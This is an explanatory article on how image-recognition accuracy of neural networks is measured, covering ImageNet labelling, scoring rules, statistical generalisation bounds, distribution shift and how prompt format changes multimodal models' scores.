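# How accurately neural networks recognise what people show them, and what that accuracy depends on

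## What the claim says and how recognition accuracy is measured

Image recognition is the task of naming what an image shows. Since 2012 the most accurate systems for it have been neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. A training procedure tunes these numbers on examples to make the network's outputs match the correct answers. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image one class, such as "pier" or "computer mouse", from a fixed list. Researchers measure its accuracy by running it on images that people have already labelled and counting how often its answers match the labels.

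An accuracy figure therefore applies to a particular set of images, list of names and rule for counting matches. Without those details, the claim that "neural networks recognise images almost perfectly" can mean several things, some much easier to defend than others.

### Three strengths of the claim

The narrowest reading, here called the fixed-list claim, concerns a fixed list of classes and a held-out test set, meaning labelled images from the same source as the training images but not used in training. The *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, makes this claim when it reports that leading systems now meet or exceed the established human level on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. A Microsoft team announced a similar result in 2015. Eckel, in *Microsoft Researchers’ Algorithm Sets ImageNet Challenge Milestone*, wrote only that the system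 had overtaken people at classifying the objects defined in the ImageNet challenge.

A broader reading, the ordinary-photograph claim, covers any ordinary photograph, whoever took it and wherever it came from. Smithsonian Magazine's *Computers Are Getting Much Better at Image Recognition* makes a similarly broad claim about images in general, though with a lower figure. It reports that computers could correctly identify the contents of an image about 60 percent of the time fifteen years earlier, and that success rates near 90 percent are now common. It adds that many systems still fail some very simple vision tests.

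The broadest reading, the any-image claim, covers anything a person might show a network, including sketches, blurred pictures, odd angles and pictures altered to mislead it. Writers on AI alignment, the field concerned with getting AI systems to do what people intend, come closest to making this claim. *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that human and machine vision agree "to a very large extent", but then describes failures that are extremely rare as a proportion of all images and still enormous in number. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, an essay questioning the argument that advanced AI threatens human survival, says that deep learning can learn what faces look like "better than you can". Its evidence is a set of faces generated by a network, so the remark concerns what networks can learn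 about appearance and bears only indirectly on whether they name things correctly.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. A high score on a held-out test set directly supports the fixed-list claim, provided the labels are sound. It supports the ordinary-photograph claim only if the test images resemble the photographs people take, which researchers can check by collecting new photographs and testing again. A test score can't establish the any-image claim, because the score is an average and the claim covers every image. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, another alignment essay, explains that training can produce a network that is right virtually all of the time but still wrong on many images, which an adversary can search for.

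Some failures occur without an adversary. In Stanford HAI's 2026 figures, the best model read 50.1 percent of analog clocks correctly, compared with 90.1 percent for people. The University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes AI systems that struggled to match one blobby shape to another and to make out overlapping shapes. These tasks are harder than naming an object, and an image classifier only has to label the picture "analog clock". These results therefore weaken the any-image claim but don't affect the fixed-list claim.

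### From pixels to a name

The network that Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton built for the 2012 ImageNet competition is a convenient example because much later work took it as a model. *Recent progress in image recognition*, a textbook chapter from Engineering LibreTexts, describes it layer by layer. The input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value, so the network receives 3 × 224 × 224, or 150,528, numbers.

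The first layer passes 96 small filters across the image. A filter is a grid of weights covering a patch of 11 by 11 pixels. At each position the network multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the results, then moves the filter along by four pixels and does the same again. The sum is large where the patch resembles the pattern in the weights, for instance an edge at a certain angle. Four more layers of this kind follow, each working on the output of the one before, so that later filters can respond to larger and more complicated patterns. Two layers of 4,096 units then combine what the filters found across the whole image, and a final layer produces 1,000 scores, one per class. A last step, the softmax, turns the scores z into positive numbers p that add up to one:

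pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The class with the largest p is the network's answer.

Such a network stores all its knowledge in its weights, of which this one has about 60 million. Training starts with random weights. It runs a batch of labelled images through the network and computes an error for each image, usually −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the labelled class. The error is about 0.1 if p is 0.9 and about 4.6 if p is 0.01. Training then uses calculus to find which way to adjust each weight to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over more than a million images. Nobody gives the network a description of a computer mouse, so it can learn to predict that label from anything in the pixels that helps, including a desk.

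A network with 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images can also fit peculiarities of the individual training images. Its accuracy on those images is a poor guide to its accuracy on others, so researchers score it on the held-out set.

The network just described is a supervised classifier, meaning that it is trained on images labelled with the same list of classes used in the test. It does not use words. Each class is a numbered output, and a person looks up the name afterwards.

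An image-text model, such as CLIP or SigLIP, learns from captioned images to convert an image and a piece of text into two lists of numbers that are close together when the text fits the image. To use it as a classifier, someone supplies the class names, and the model picks the name closest to the image. It needs no labelled examples of those classes, but its accuracy depends on the wording. *Image Recognition with VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues) describes earlier methods that improved recognition by changing only the text. Poor names can also reduce accuracy. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) points out that ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine. A supervised classifier has a separate output for each class, but an image-text model given only the word "crane" for both cannot tell them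 apart.

Multimodal language models, such as GPT, Gemini, Claude and Qwen-VL, take an image and a question and answer in free text. Such a model might describe a photograph of a desk as "a wireless mouse next to a laptop", which is sensible but matches no class name. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of getting a class name from these models. The tester can let the model answer freely, convert the answer into numbers with a text encoder and take the nearest class name. The tester can also put all 1,000 names in the prompt and ask the model to choose one, though models sometimes reply with a name that is not on the list. The third method is a multiple-choice question with, say, four names, which is far easier than choosing among a thousand. The recognition score of these models therefore also depends on how the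 tester asks the question and matches the reply to a class name.

### The test collections and where their labels came from

Much of the measurement has been done on three collections of images. MNIST, which dates from 1998, consists of handwritten digits in ten classes, 0 to 9. Engineering LibreTexts says it is now used mainly for teaching. *Deep Learning in Vision*, an Oregon State University course page, gives accuracies above 99 percent for MNIST but warns that digits are fairly easy and that arbitrary objects such as dogs, cars and trees are much harder. CIFAR-10 is harder than MNIST. It has 60,000 colour photographs of everyday things in ten classes, each photograph only 32 by 32 pixels, according to *Image Classification* on CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark results.

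Most statements about human-level recognition are based on results from ImageNet-1k, a collection of labelled images. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) lists 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 for each class) and 100,000 test images. The classes include tools, foods, vehicles, places and 120 breeds of dog. The organisers kept the labels of the test images secret, so researchers use the validation images as their held-out test set, and "accuracy on ImageNet" nearly always means accuracy on those 50,000 images.

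The organisers labelled the images in two stages. First, they took their classes from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and entered the words for each class into several image search engines. To get more pictures, they also tried longer phrases, such as "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound" for the whippet, a small greyhound-like dog, and repeated searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Then they paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to read the definition of each class and pick out the images that contained such an object. They kept an image if a convincing majority of workers agreed. The organisers afterwards checked 1,500 test images by hand and found 5 errors, a precision of 99.7 percent, but later audits have found far more errors.

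Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *From ImageNet to Image Classification* that the workers never chose among classes and did not know what the other classes were. Each image already had a proposed label from the search, and the workers only said whether it was valid, with instructions to ignore any clutter. In effect, each worker answered the question "is there a computer mouse in this picture?", whereas a classifier has to answer "which of these 1,000 things is this a picture of?" The two questions have the same answer for a close-up of a mouse on a white background, but often not for a picture of a desk.

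### Scoring one photograph of a desk

One of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images shows a desk and is labelled "computer mouse". For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) asked trained annotators to re-examine it and mark every object on ImageNet's list that a viewer notices at once. They found eight, all of them correct labels: the mouse, a computer keyboard, its space bar, the desk, a cellular telephone, a sweatshirt, a T-shirt and a window shade. The paper explains that the original label in such images typically comes from the search query that found the picture, and often does not name the most prominent object.

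Whether a network gets this photograph right depends on the scoring rule. Top-1 accuracy is the share of test images for which the network's first answer matches the label. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the label is among the network's top five answers. Multi-label scoring accepts any listed class that is present in the image. Four imaginary networks would score as follows.

| First answer | "Computer mouse" among the top five? | Top-1 | Top-5 | Multi-label |
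|---|---|---|---|---|
| computer mouse | yes | right | right | right |
| computer keyboard | yes | wrong | right | right |
| cellular telephone | no | wrong | wrong | right |
| printer (not in the photograph) | yes | wrong | right | wrong |

The telephone and printer examples show how the two lenient rules differ. Top-5 scoring counts a response as correct if the expected label is among the model's first five answers, even when the first answer is wrong. With multi-label scoring, an unexpected answer is counted as correct if it is true of the image.

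Top-1 accuracy can count a correct answer as an error, and on some classes it must do so often. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) shows another desk, labelled "monitor", in a picture that also contains a mouse, a keyboard, a lamp and a desktop computer. Both this photograph and the one described above contain a mouse, but "computer mouse" would be counted as correct only for the earlier one. In the paper's new labels, 87 percent of the images in the class "desktop computer" also contain a monitor and 78 percent a keyboard. A recogniser that identified every object in these images and named one at random would score only about 30 percent on that class. To score higher, it would need some knowledge of which object the label tends to name.

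The competition used top-5 accuracy to soften this problem. Engineering LibreTexts gives the example of a labrador chasing a soccer ball, where it would be harsh to penalise a network for answering "soccer ball". The 2012 network scored 84.7 percent by the top-5 rule and 63.3 percent by the top-1 rule. Part of that gap is undeserved credit. Tsipras and colleagues note that top-5 scoring inflates accuracy on images with a single object, where at most one of the five guesses can be correct. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, so a network that recognises a terrier but is unsure of the breed gets five tries at naming it.

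Multi-label scoring accepts the name of any object in the image, so it suits pictures of several objects, such as a crowded desk. Tsipras and colleagues had annotators re-label 10,000 validation images and found objects from two or more classes in over a fifth of them. Every model they tested had a top-1 accuracy roughly ten percentage points lower on those images. When they rescored the same answers with the multi-label rule, the gap almost disappeared.

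Multi-label accuracy is the share of images i for which the model's first answer, pᵢ, belongs to the set of correct labels, Lᵢ. The scorer still has to choose which labels go in Lᵢ and how to treat images for which it is empty. In their 2026 comparison of model types, Kisel and colleagues enlarge Lᵢ with classes that mean the same thing, so that "laptop" counts as correct for "notebook computer". When Lᵢ is empty because the image shows nothing on the list, they count every answer as correct. Such images make up 4.3 percent of their set, so they contribute 4.3 percentage points to every model's accuracy. Beyer and colleagues drop these images instead.

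This rule also makes pictures with more objects easier. A blind guess among 1,000 classes has a 0.1 percent chance of matching a single label and a 0.8 percent chance of matching one of the eight objects on the desk. Volkov and colleagues call multi-label evaluation permissive for this reason and warn against comparing its results with the single-label figures of the past decade. Their remedy is to cut the photograph into pieces with one annotated object each and have the model classify every piece, so that each has a single right answer.

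### When the images change

All of these rules describe performance only on the images used in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the images used to train and test a model and those it is given later, which "systematically deviate" from the training images (*Machine Learning for Science*, 2022). Experiments commonly use the ImageNet validation set as the unshifted images, as *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) does, and corrupted pictures, artistic renditions or newly collected photographs as the shifted ones.

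Even ImageNet's own training and validation images do not match exactly. The organisers gathered the validation images by the same method but up to three years later, and a 2024 survey of ImageNet's flaws by Kisel and colleagues found resulting mismatches in individual classes. The training images for "canoe" are mostly canoes, with some kayaks and other boats, while the validation images are all kayaks. Of the 50 validation images for "planetarium", 34 show the same building in Buenos Aires. Kisel and colleagues see no effective way to repair such mismatches, and suggest that one could even regard them as a feature, because in real use the training images and the later ones never come from an identical distribution.

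## What statistical theory guarantees about new images

Statistical theory guarantees that a network's accuracy on test images is very likely to be close to its accuracy on future images if three conditions hold. First, the test images are independent draws from one distribution, which is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible pair of image and label. Second, future images come from the same distribution, so there is no distribution shift. Third, nobody used the test images in building the network.

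### The bound for one network and one test

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent quantities, puts a number on "close". Let a be the network's accuracy over the whole distribution and â its accuracy on n test images. For any margin ε,

P(|â − a| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives the margin that holds with 95 percent confidence:

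ε = √(ln 40 / 2n)

For ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, ε is 0.0061, or about 0.6 percentage points. If a network scores 90 percent on them, its accuracy on further images from the same source should lie between 89.4 and 90.6 percent. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would require about 1.8 million images.

The formula includes no property of the network, such as its size or training, so the guarantee depends entirely on the assumptions. ImageNet fits the independence assumption poorly in places. For example, its 34 validation photographs of one planetarium provide less information than photographs of 34 different planetariums would. The guarantee also covers only agreement with the labels. If 5 percent of the labels are wrong, the bound applies to agreement with future labels that are wrong equally often.

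### Why the guarantee needs held-out images

The formula does not apply to a network's score on its own training images. An older line of theory tried to derive a guarantee from that score by limiting what the network could learn. If a family of networks is too simple to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to the training images is evidence of a real pattern.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested whether image classifiers are simple in this sense. They replaced the training labels of CIFAR-10 with random classes and left the training procedure unchanged. A network with about 1.6 million weights learned the assigned label of every training image. It scored 9.8 percent on the test images, about what guessing among ten classes would achieve. With the true labels, the same network also fitted every training image but scored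 85.8 percent on the test. A larger network reproduced 95.2 percent of more than a million random labels on ImageNet. Networks could also fit labels attached to images of random noise.

Two networks of the same design both had perfect training scores, but the one trained on true labels had a test accuracy of 86 percent and the one trained on random labels had 10 percent. A guarantee based only on the design and the training score has to cover both networks, so it cannot be higher than 10 percent. The usual techniques for discouraging memorisation explain little of the true-label network's accuracy, since random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised it only from 85.8 to 89.1 percent. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that these results are a problem for the older theory because a learner restricted to simple patterns would have failed to fit the random labels,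 which a network of this design fitted perfectly.

These experiments don't undermine the held-out guarantee, because the memorising network's failure was immediately clear from its results on the test set. Guaranteeing a deep network's accuracy before training would require an absurd number of examples, "perhaps trillions or more", according to the textbook chapter *Generalization in Classification* in Dive into Deep Learning, so practitioners train first and then certify accuracy on test images.

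Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the random-label experiments and looked for signs of memorisation inside the networks. For each class, they recorded how often each connection between units carried a large signal, then measured how much these patterns differed between classes. A score of zero means no difference. On ImageNet, the average score was 0.008 for an untrained network, 0.012 after training on random labels and 0.365 after training on true labels. By this measure, the memorising network barely treated the classes differently. When they gave the network trained on true labels artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, its score fell to 0.064. However, three alternative measures gave no consistent pattern. The score may help identify a suspect network, but it can't replace a test because it doesn't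 translate into a limit on the error rate.

### What reusing a test set does to the bound

Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the same 50,000 ImageNet images. If they had fixed all the networks before looking at any test score, this would matter little. For T networks fixed in advance, the 95 percent margin that covers all of them at once is

ε = √(ln(40T) / 2n)

The margin depends on the number of networks only through a logarithm, so testing 500 networks instead of one widens it from 0.6 to 1.0 points. That margin is still cautious, because Hoeffding's inequality holds even for the least favourable accuracy. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, calculated the probabilities exactly for networks with an accuracy of 75.6 percent and found that the ImageNet validation set could measure the accuracy of 257,397 such networks to within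 one point.

In practice, people look at the scores before designing the next network, which breaks the assumption that the network is independent of the test. A simple procedure shows how misleading the scores can then become. Take a test with two classes and make 500 classifiers that guess at random. Score them all, discard those that got fewer than half the images right, and combine the rest by majority vote. Each remaining classifier was slightly lucky on these images, and voting combines their small advantages. The combined classifier therefore scores above 50 percent on the test but still gets only 50 percent of new images right. With T classifiers and n images, the possible gap between the two accuracies grows roughly as √(T/n), which is around 10 points for 500 classifiers and 50,000 images. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes this dependence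 on the number of models as exponentially worse than when the models are fixed in advance.

Using a fresh test set for every network would restore the guarantee, but it would require many labelled images. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives a formula for the number needed, which comes to about 25 million for 500 rounds with a margin of error of one percentage point.

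The worst case does not seem to have happened on ImageNet. New test sets collected by the original method have shown little sign of overfitting from reuse, although scores on them are lower for other reasons. Mania and colleagues suggest this is because models tend to make the same errors. In pairwise comparisons of 66 ImageNet models, both models were right or both wrong on 85 percent of images on average, against 62 percent if their errors had been independent. A new model that largely repeats an old one's answers has few new chances to score well by luck. Having many classes also helps. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) proves that, in the worst case, the number of test-set queries needed to produce a given bias grows at least in proportion to the number of classes, and ImageNet has 1,000. Test-set reuse is therefore probably a small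 part of the practical problem, even though it leaves a gap in the formal guarantee.

### What 99 percent means when the guarantee holds

Even when a detector's accuracy is correctly measured at 99 percent, most of its alarms can be false. For example, a detector might look for an object that appears in 1 image in 1,000, and be right on 99 percent of images with the object and 99 percent of images without it. In 100,000 images, it would find the object in 99 of the 100 that contain it, but would also raise false alarms on 1 percent of the other 99,900, or 999 images. Only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9 percent, would be correct.

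The accuracy measurement is correct, but it covers all images, and nearly all of them are empty. A program that never raised an alarm would be right 99.9 percent of the time. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to drop from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 1,000.

If a network is 99 percent accurate and its errors are independent, the chance that it reads 100 images without a mistake is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. The chance is already down to about 50 percent after 69 images. Clustered errors would change these figures without changing the accuracy. In the extreme case, 99 out of 100 batches could be free of errors and the remaining batch entirely wrong, perhaps because of a dirty lens. Both cases average one error per 100 images, so they have the same top-1 score.

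### When the mix of images changes

The same-distribution assumption is the one that the ordinary-photograph claim puts under most pressure. Suppose that a network reads 99 percent of common images correctly and 60 percent of rare ones, such as objects seen from behind. If rare images make up a share r of the total, its overall accuracy is

0.99 × (1 − r) + 0.60 × r

The same network is about 97 percent accurate when r is 5 percent, as in the test, and 79.5 percent accurate when half of the images it is used on are of the rare kind. A larger test set with the same share of rare images would only make the 97 percent estimate more precise.

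Statisticians distinguish two simple ways a distribution can change. Here S is the source distribution, which supplied the training and test images, T is the target distribution, which supplies images once the network is in use, x is an image, and y is its label.

- **Covariate shift:** some kinds of image become more or less frequent, but the right label for any given image stays the same. In symbols, P_T(x) ≠ P_S(x) while P_T(y | x) = P_S(y | x).
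- **Label shift:** some classes become more or less frequent, but the images within each class look as they did before. In symbols, P_T(y) ≠ P_S(y) while P_T(x | y) = P_S(x | y).

The change from 5 to 50 percent rare images is a covariate shift if the labelling rule stays fixed. A label shift occurs if half of the detector's test images contained the object but only 1 in 1,000 images does in use. The detector's accuracy stays at 99 percent, but the share of its alarms that are correct falls from 99 to 9 percent.

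Real changes are often neither label shift nor covariate shift. The "canoe" class in ImageNet's validation set includes kayaks, so the look of the class has changed, which violates the conditions for label shift. If one team of annotators labels a photograph of a desk "computer mouse" and another labels the same photograph "monitor", the conditions for covariate shift don't hold either.

Under covariate shift, a tester can sometimes predict the new accuracy without any new labels by giving each test image the weight P_T(x) / P_S(x). In the example, every rare image counts 0.50/0.05 = 10 times and every common image 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53 times. The weighted score is 79.5 percent, which matches the accuracy on the new images. It is less certain than the original score because it depends heavily on the rare images. Only 2,500 of the 50,000 test images are rare, and the Hoeffding margin for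 those alone is 2.7 points.

The method also requires overlap, which means that any image that can occur in the target must also be possible in the source. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, call both overlap and covariate shift strong conditions and note that no statistical test can verify covariate shift. If a network is shown sketches but its test set contained only photographs, there are no sketches in the test set to reweight. This kind of correction therefore can't support a claim that covers every possible image.

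### Bounds for a changed distribution

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, derived a limit on the target error that does not assume covariate shift. It applies to problems with two classes. For a classifier h from a family H, and leaving out a term for the limited number of images, the bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The first term, ε_S(h), is the classifier's error on the source, which an ordinary test measures. The second, d(S, T), is a divergence, which measures how much the source and target distributions differ in ways that affect the classifiers in H. Any two classifiers in H disagree on some fraction of source images and some fraction of target images. The divergence is twice the largest difference between these two fractions for any pair. The third term, λ, is the error of the best joint classifier, which is the lowest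 sum of source error and target error that any single classifier in H achieves.

The proof compares h with that best joint classifier, h*. On target images, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement on the target exceeds their disagreement on the source by at most ½ d(S, T). On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding the errors and ½ d(S, T) gives the three terms.

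The bound implies that low source error carries over to the target if λ is small and the two distributions are hard to tell apart. If λ is large, no classifier in the family does well on both kinds of image, so training on the source alone can't be expected to give good results on the target.

The bound is much less useful for estimating the error numerically. Suppose the new images come from a camera that adds a faint tint. A flexible family of networks will contain two classifiers that agree on every old image and disagree on every tinted one. Half the divergence is then 1, and the bound allows an error of 100 percent or more, even if the tint has no effect on the network in use. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022), a survey, attributes this looseness to taking the worst case over both classifiers. Estimating λ also requires labelled target images, and anyone who has enough of those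 can measure the target accuracy directly.

Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds of this type and found that none of the original papers had computed its whole bound. They adapted four and computed them on handwritten digits and chest X-rays, mixing the collections so that covariate shift and overlap held by construction. At first, all four bounds allowed an error above 100 percent. Some became informative when the researchers used part of the training data to choose the starting weights and measured only how far the rest of training moved the weights from there. The resulting guarantee covers the average of many randomly perturbed networks, not any single network. It was also obtained under conditions that users could not check outside the laboratory.

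Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, avoid the worst case over all pairs by fixing one classifier, the one whose error they want to bound. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with it on source images and disagree with it on unlabelled target images. If even the critic can't disagree with it much on the target images, the true labels probably don't either. The bound on target error is the classifier's source error plus the critic's disagreement with it on the target minus their disagreement on the source, with an allowance for sample size.

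In tests on 11 image collections, the true error stayed within this limit in 98.9 percent of cases for networks trained by ordinary methods. It stayed within the estimates of four earlier methods in at most 30 percent of cases, but those methods are designed to give the best estimate rather than a safe limit. The limit was less precise, differing from the true error by 15 points on average, compared with about 7 for the better estimates. For networks trained specifically to hide the difference between source and target, the limit held in only 75 percent of cases, because that training also makes disagreement harder for the critic to find. The method still assumes that the true labels differ from the classifier's answers no more than the critic does. Rosenfeld and Garg state that a bound under distribution shift is impossible without some assumption of this kind.

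### Equal test scores and unequal networks

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) found in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that choosing the network with the best ordinary test score does not always avoid the need for such assumptions, even among networks trained in the same way. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other chance elements of training. The copies' top-1 accuracies clustered around 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

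On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. The ordinary test score did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the damaged images. D'Amour and colleagues attribute this to underspecification, which means that many different networks fit the training data and score about equally well on the test, and chance determines which one training produces. Similarly, the equation x + y = 10 has many solutions, which give different values of x − y.

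Underspecification differs from the better-known problem of shortcuts, which are misleading cues that predict the label in the training images. If relying on a shortcut improves accuracy on those images, every network trained on them should tend to learn it and fail in the same way. With underspecification, the data may allow a sound solution, but nothing in the procedure selects it.

Hoeffding's bound holds for all 50 copies at once on the ordinary test, with a margin of 0.9 points, but it does not cover pixelated images. Underspecification does not explain most of the accuracy lost on those images, because the copies averaged only 19.7 percent and even a lucky seed gave a poor result. On ObjectNet, a collection of photographs that show objects in varied positions and settings, the standard deviation of the copies' accuracies was only 0.2 points. Yet on average, two copies gave different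 answers on 51 percent of those photographs, compared with 16 percent on ImageNet.

More training data did not remove the effect. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with 30 copies of a larger model first trained on 300 million images. Their accuracy on ImageNet averaged 86.2 percent, again with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but the standard deviation was 1.9 points on images with severely reduced contrast.

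They found the same problem in a medical classifier that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. Ten versions, identical except for the random starting point of their final training, performed alike on the standard test but varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. Two of the versions had confidence scores that matched the true frequency of disease about equally well for the four familiar camera types, but for the fifth, one version's scores matched it much better than the other's. A clinic with the new camera would have needed labelled images from that camera to choose between the two, because their standard test results were so similar.

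## Benchmark scores and how the question is put

Published recognition scores range from above 99 percent to below 50 percent. Much of that variation is due to how the question is put more than to the network, since choosing among ten classes is far easier than naming a breed of dog without a list.

### From ten classes to a thousand

The fixed-list claim holds most strongly for short lists. The best networks exceed 99 percent accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, so they get fewer than 100 of the 10,000 images in each test set wrong. Both results are years old, and so few errors remain that neither collection is much use for telling good networks apart.

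Progress on ImageNet's thousand classes took longer. Russakovsky and colleagues give a top-5 error (100 percent minus top-5 accuracy) of 28.2 percent for the winner of the first competition, in 2010. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network reduced the error to 16.4 percent in 2012, when the runner-up had 26.2 percent. The better-known figure for their network, 84.7 percent top-5 accuracy (15.3 percent error), comes from a version trained on additional images. The winning error fell to 11.7 percent in 2013 and 6.7 percent in 2014.

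Accuracy varied widely between the classes in these averages. For each class, Russakovsky and colleagues took the best result that any entry achieved between 2012 and 2014. That result was perfect for 121 of the 1,000 classes, including "red fox" and "stingray". It was 59 percent for the hardest class, and "hook", "water bottle", "velvet" and "restaurant" were among the hard ones. The share of the picture that an object filled correlated only weakly with accuracy (0.14). Objects with some surface texture were easier to recognise than plain ones.

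Later work mostly reports top-1 accuracy, which leaves more room for improvement. The scores in this table after 2012 come from Codesota's *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, a list of published results.

| Network | Year of publication | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton's network | 2012 | 63.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 2015 | 78.6 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 2019 | 84.4 |
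| ViT-H/14 | 2020 | 88.55 |
| ViT-G/14 | 2021 | 90.45 |
| CoCa | 2022 | 91.0 |

Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 25 points in the first eight years and by 2.5 points in the next two. Codesota lists no model above CoCa, an image-text model that Google trained further on ImageNet's labelled images, and describes the benchmark as saturated. At 91 percent accuracy, a network's answer still differs from the label on 4,500 of the 50,000 validation images. Some of those labels are wrong, so even a flawless recogniser would score below 100 percent.

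### Where "better than humans" came from

The Microsoft network that beat the human error rate in 2015 had a top-5 error of just under 5 percent. The human rate was 5.1 percent and came from one person, who labelled 1,500 test images for Russakovsky and colleagues by choosing from the full list of classes. A second person, who labelled 258 images, had an error of 12.0 percent.

With 1,500 images, the 5.1 percent has a margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points either way. The network led by only a fraction of a point, too little to show a real difference between the two. The choice of person made a much larger difference. By the second person's score, networks had already reached human level in 2013, when the winning entry's error rate was 11.7 percent.

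Both people also had to know ImageNet's list of categories. Someone who can't tell its 24 breeds of terrier apart will lose points for not knowing dog breeds, which has little to do with eyesight. A fairer test would train the people first and score the breeds separately from the household objects.

In *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) compared the accuracy of people and models over a year. Five trained people first marked every acceptable class for each of 40,000 images. The researchers then measured how accurately the five could classify images using all 1,000 classes. Only the latest models of 2020 matched the best of the five.

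On the 590 classes of objects, people were still more accurate than the best model, by 4 percentage points on ImageNet and about 10 on ImageNetV2. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected ImageNetV2, a new test set, by closely following the original method, and describe it in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). Most of the other 410 classes are animals, and the models presumably made up the difference there.

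The 2015 milestone was therefore real progress on one list, but it didn't establish that networks recognised everyday objects better than people do. Top-1 accuracy has risen by two or three points since 2020. That may have closed most of the gap on ImageNet's objects, but it would not have closed the larger gap on the new photographs.

### Three ways to ask a language model for a class

In their 2026 comparison, Kisel and colleagues measured how much a multimodal language model's score depends on the way the tester gets a class name from it.

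The study used 31,250 ImageNet validation images from 625 classes and left out most wild animals, which non-experts can't label reliably. It tested five models, the strongest of which was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. All five are now old, so the differences between formats are more informative than the scores. Unless stated otherwise, the figures below use ImageNet's original labels.

In the **closed-world** format, the prompt lists all 1,000 class names. A program converts the reply to lower case and marks it wrong if it matches none of them, even if it is a shortened form of the right name. GPT-4o gave off-list replies for 5.3 percent of images and LLaVA-OneVision, an open model, for 26.8 percent. About a third of GPT-4o's off-list replies consisted of words taken from a listed name.

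Earlier studies counted every reply that was not on the list of classes as an error, which penalised some models far more than others. Kisel and colleagues instead used a text encoder to assign each such reply to the class with the nearest name. This raised LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy from 43.4 to 52.7 percent, but GPT-4o's only from 75.4 to 76.4 percent.

**Open-world.** The prompt has no list. It asks for the most specific label that fits the dominant object, with examples such as "golden retriever puppy", and the text encoder then assigns every reply to a class. This is closest to how people ordinarily use these models. Compared with the repaired closed-world format, it raised the scores of two models and lowered those of two others:

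| Model | Closed-world, exact match (%) | Closed-world, repaired (%) | Open-world (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4 | 76.4 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 63.9 | 66.7 | 68.7 |
| InternVL3.5 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 59.2 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 43.4 | 52.7 | 62.0 |

LLaVA-OneVision gained almost 19 points when it no longer had to pick from the list, so the list format caused much of its apparent weakness at recognition. Earlier researchers found that every model did worse in the open format, but they scored replies only by searching for a class name. Encoder-based scores also vary with the setup. Kisel and colleagues scored the same open-world replies from Qwen3-VL at 57.7 percent with one encoder and 68.7 percent with another that also used fuller phrasings of the class names.

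In the multiple-choice format, the prompt lists the correct class name and three wrong ones, called distractors. The model replies with a letter, so no encoder is needed.

Other details of the procedure changed the scores. When the researchers asked for a class number instead of a name, LLaVA-OneVision's closed-world accuracy on a sample of 625 images fell from 42.6 to 7.7 percent, and GPT-4o's fell from 74.2 to 70.2 percent. When they sent ten images per request instead of one, LLaVA-OneVision's accuracy fell from 42.6 to 27.2 percent, but GPT-4o's and Qwen3-VL's barely changed.

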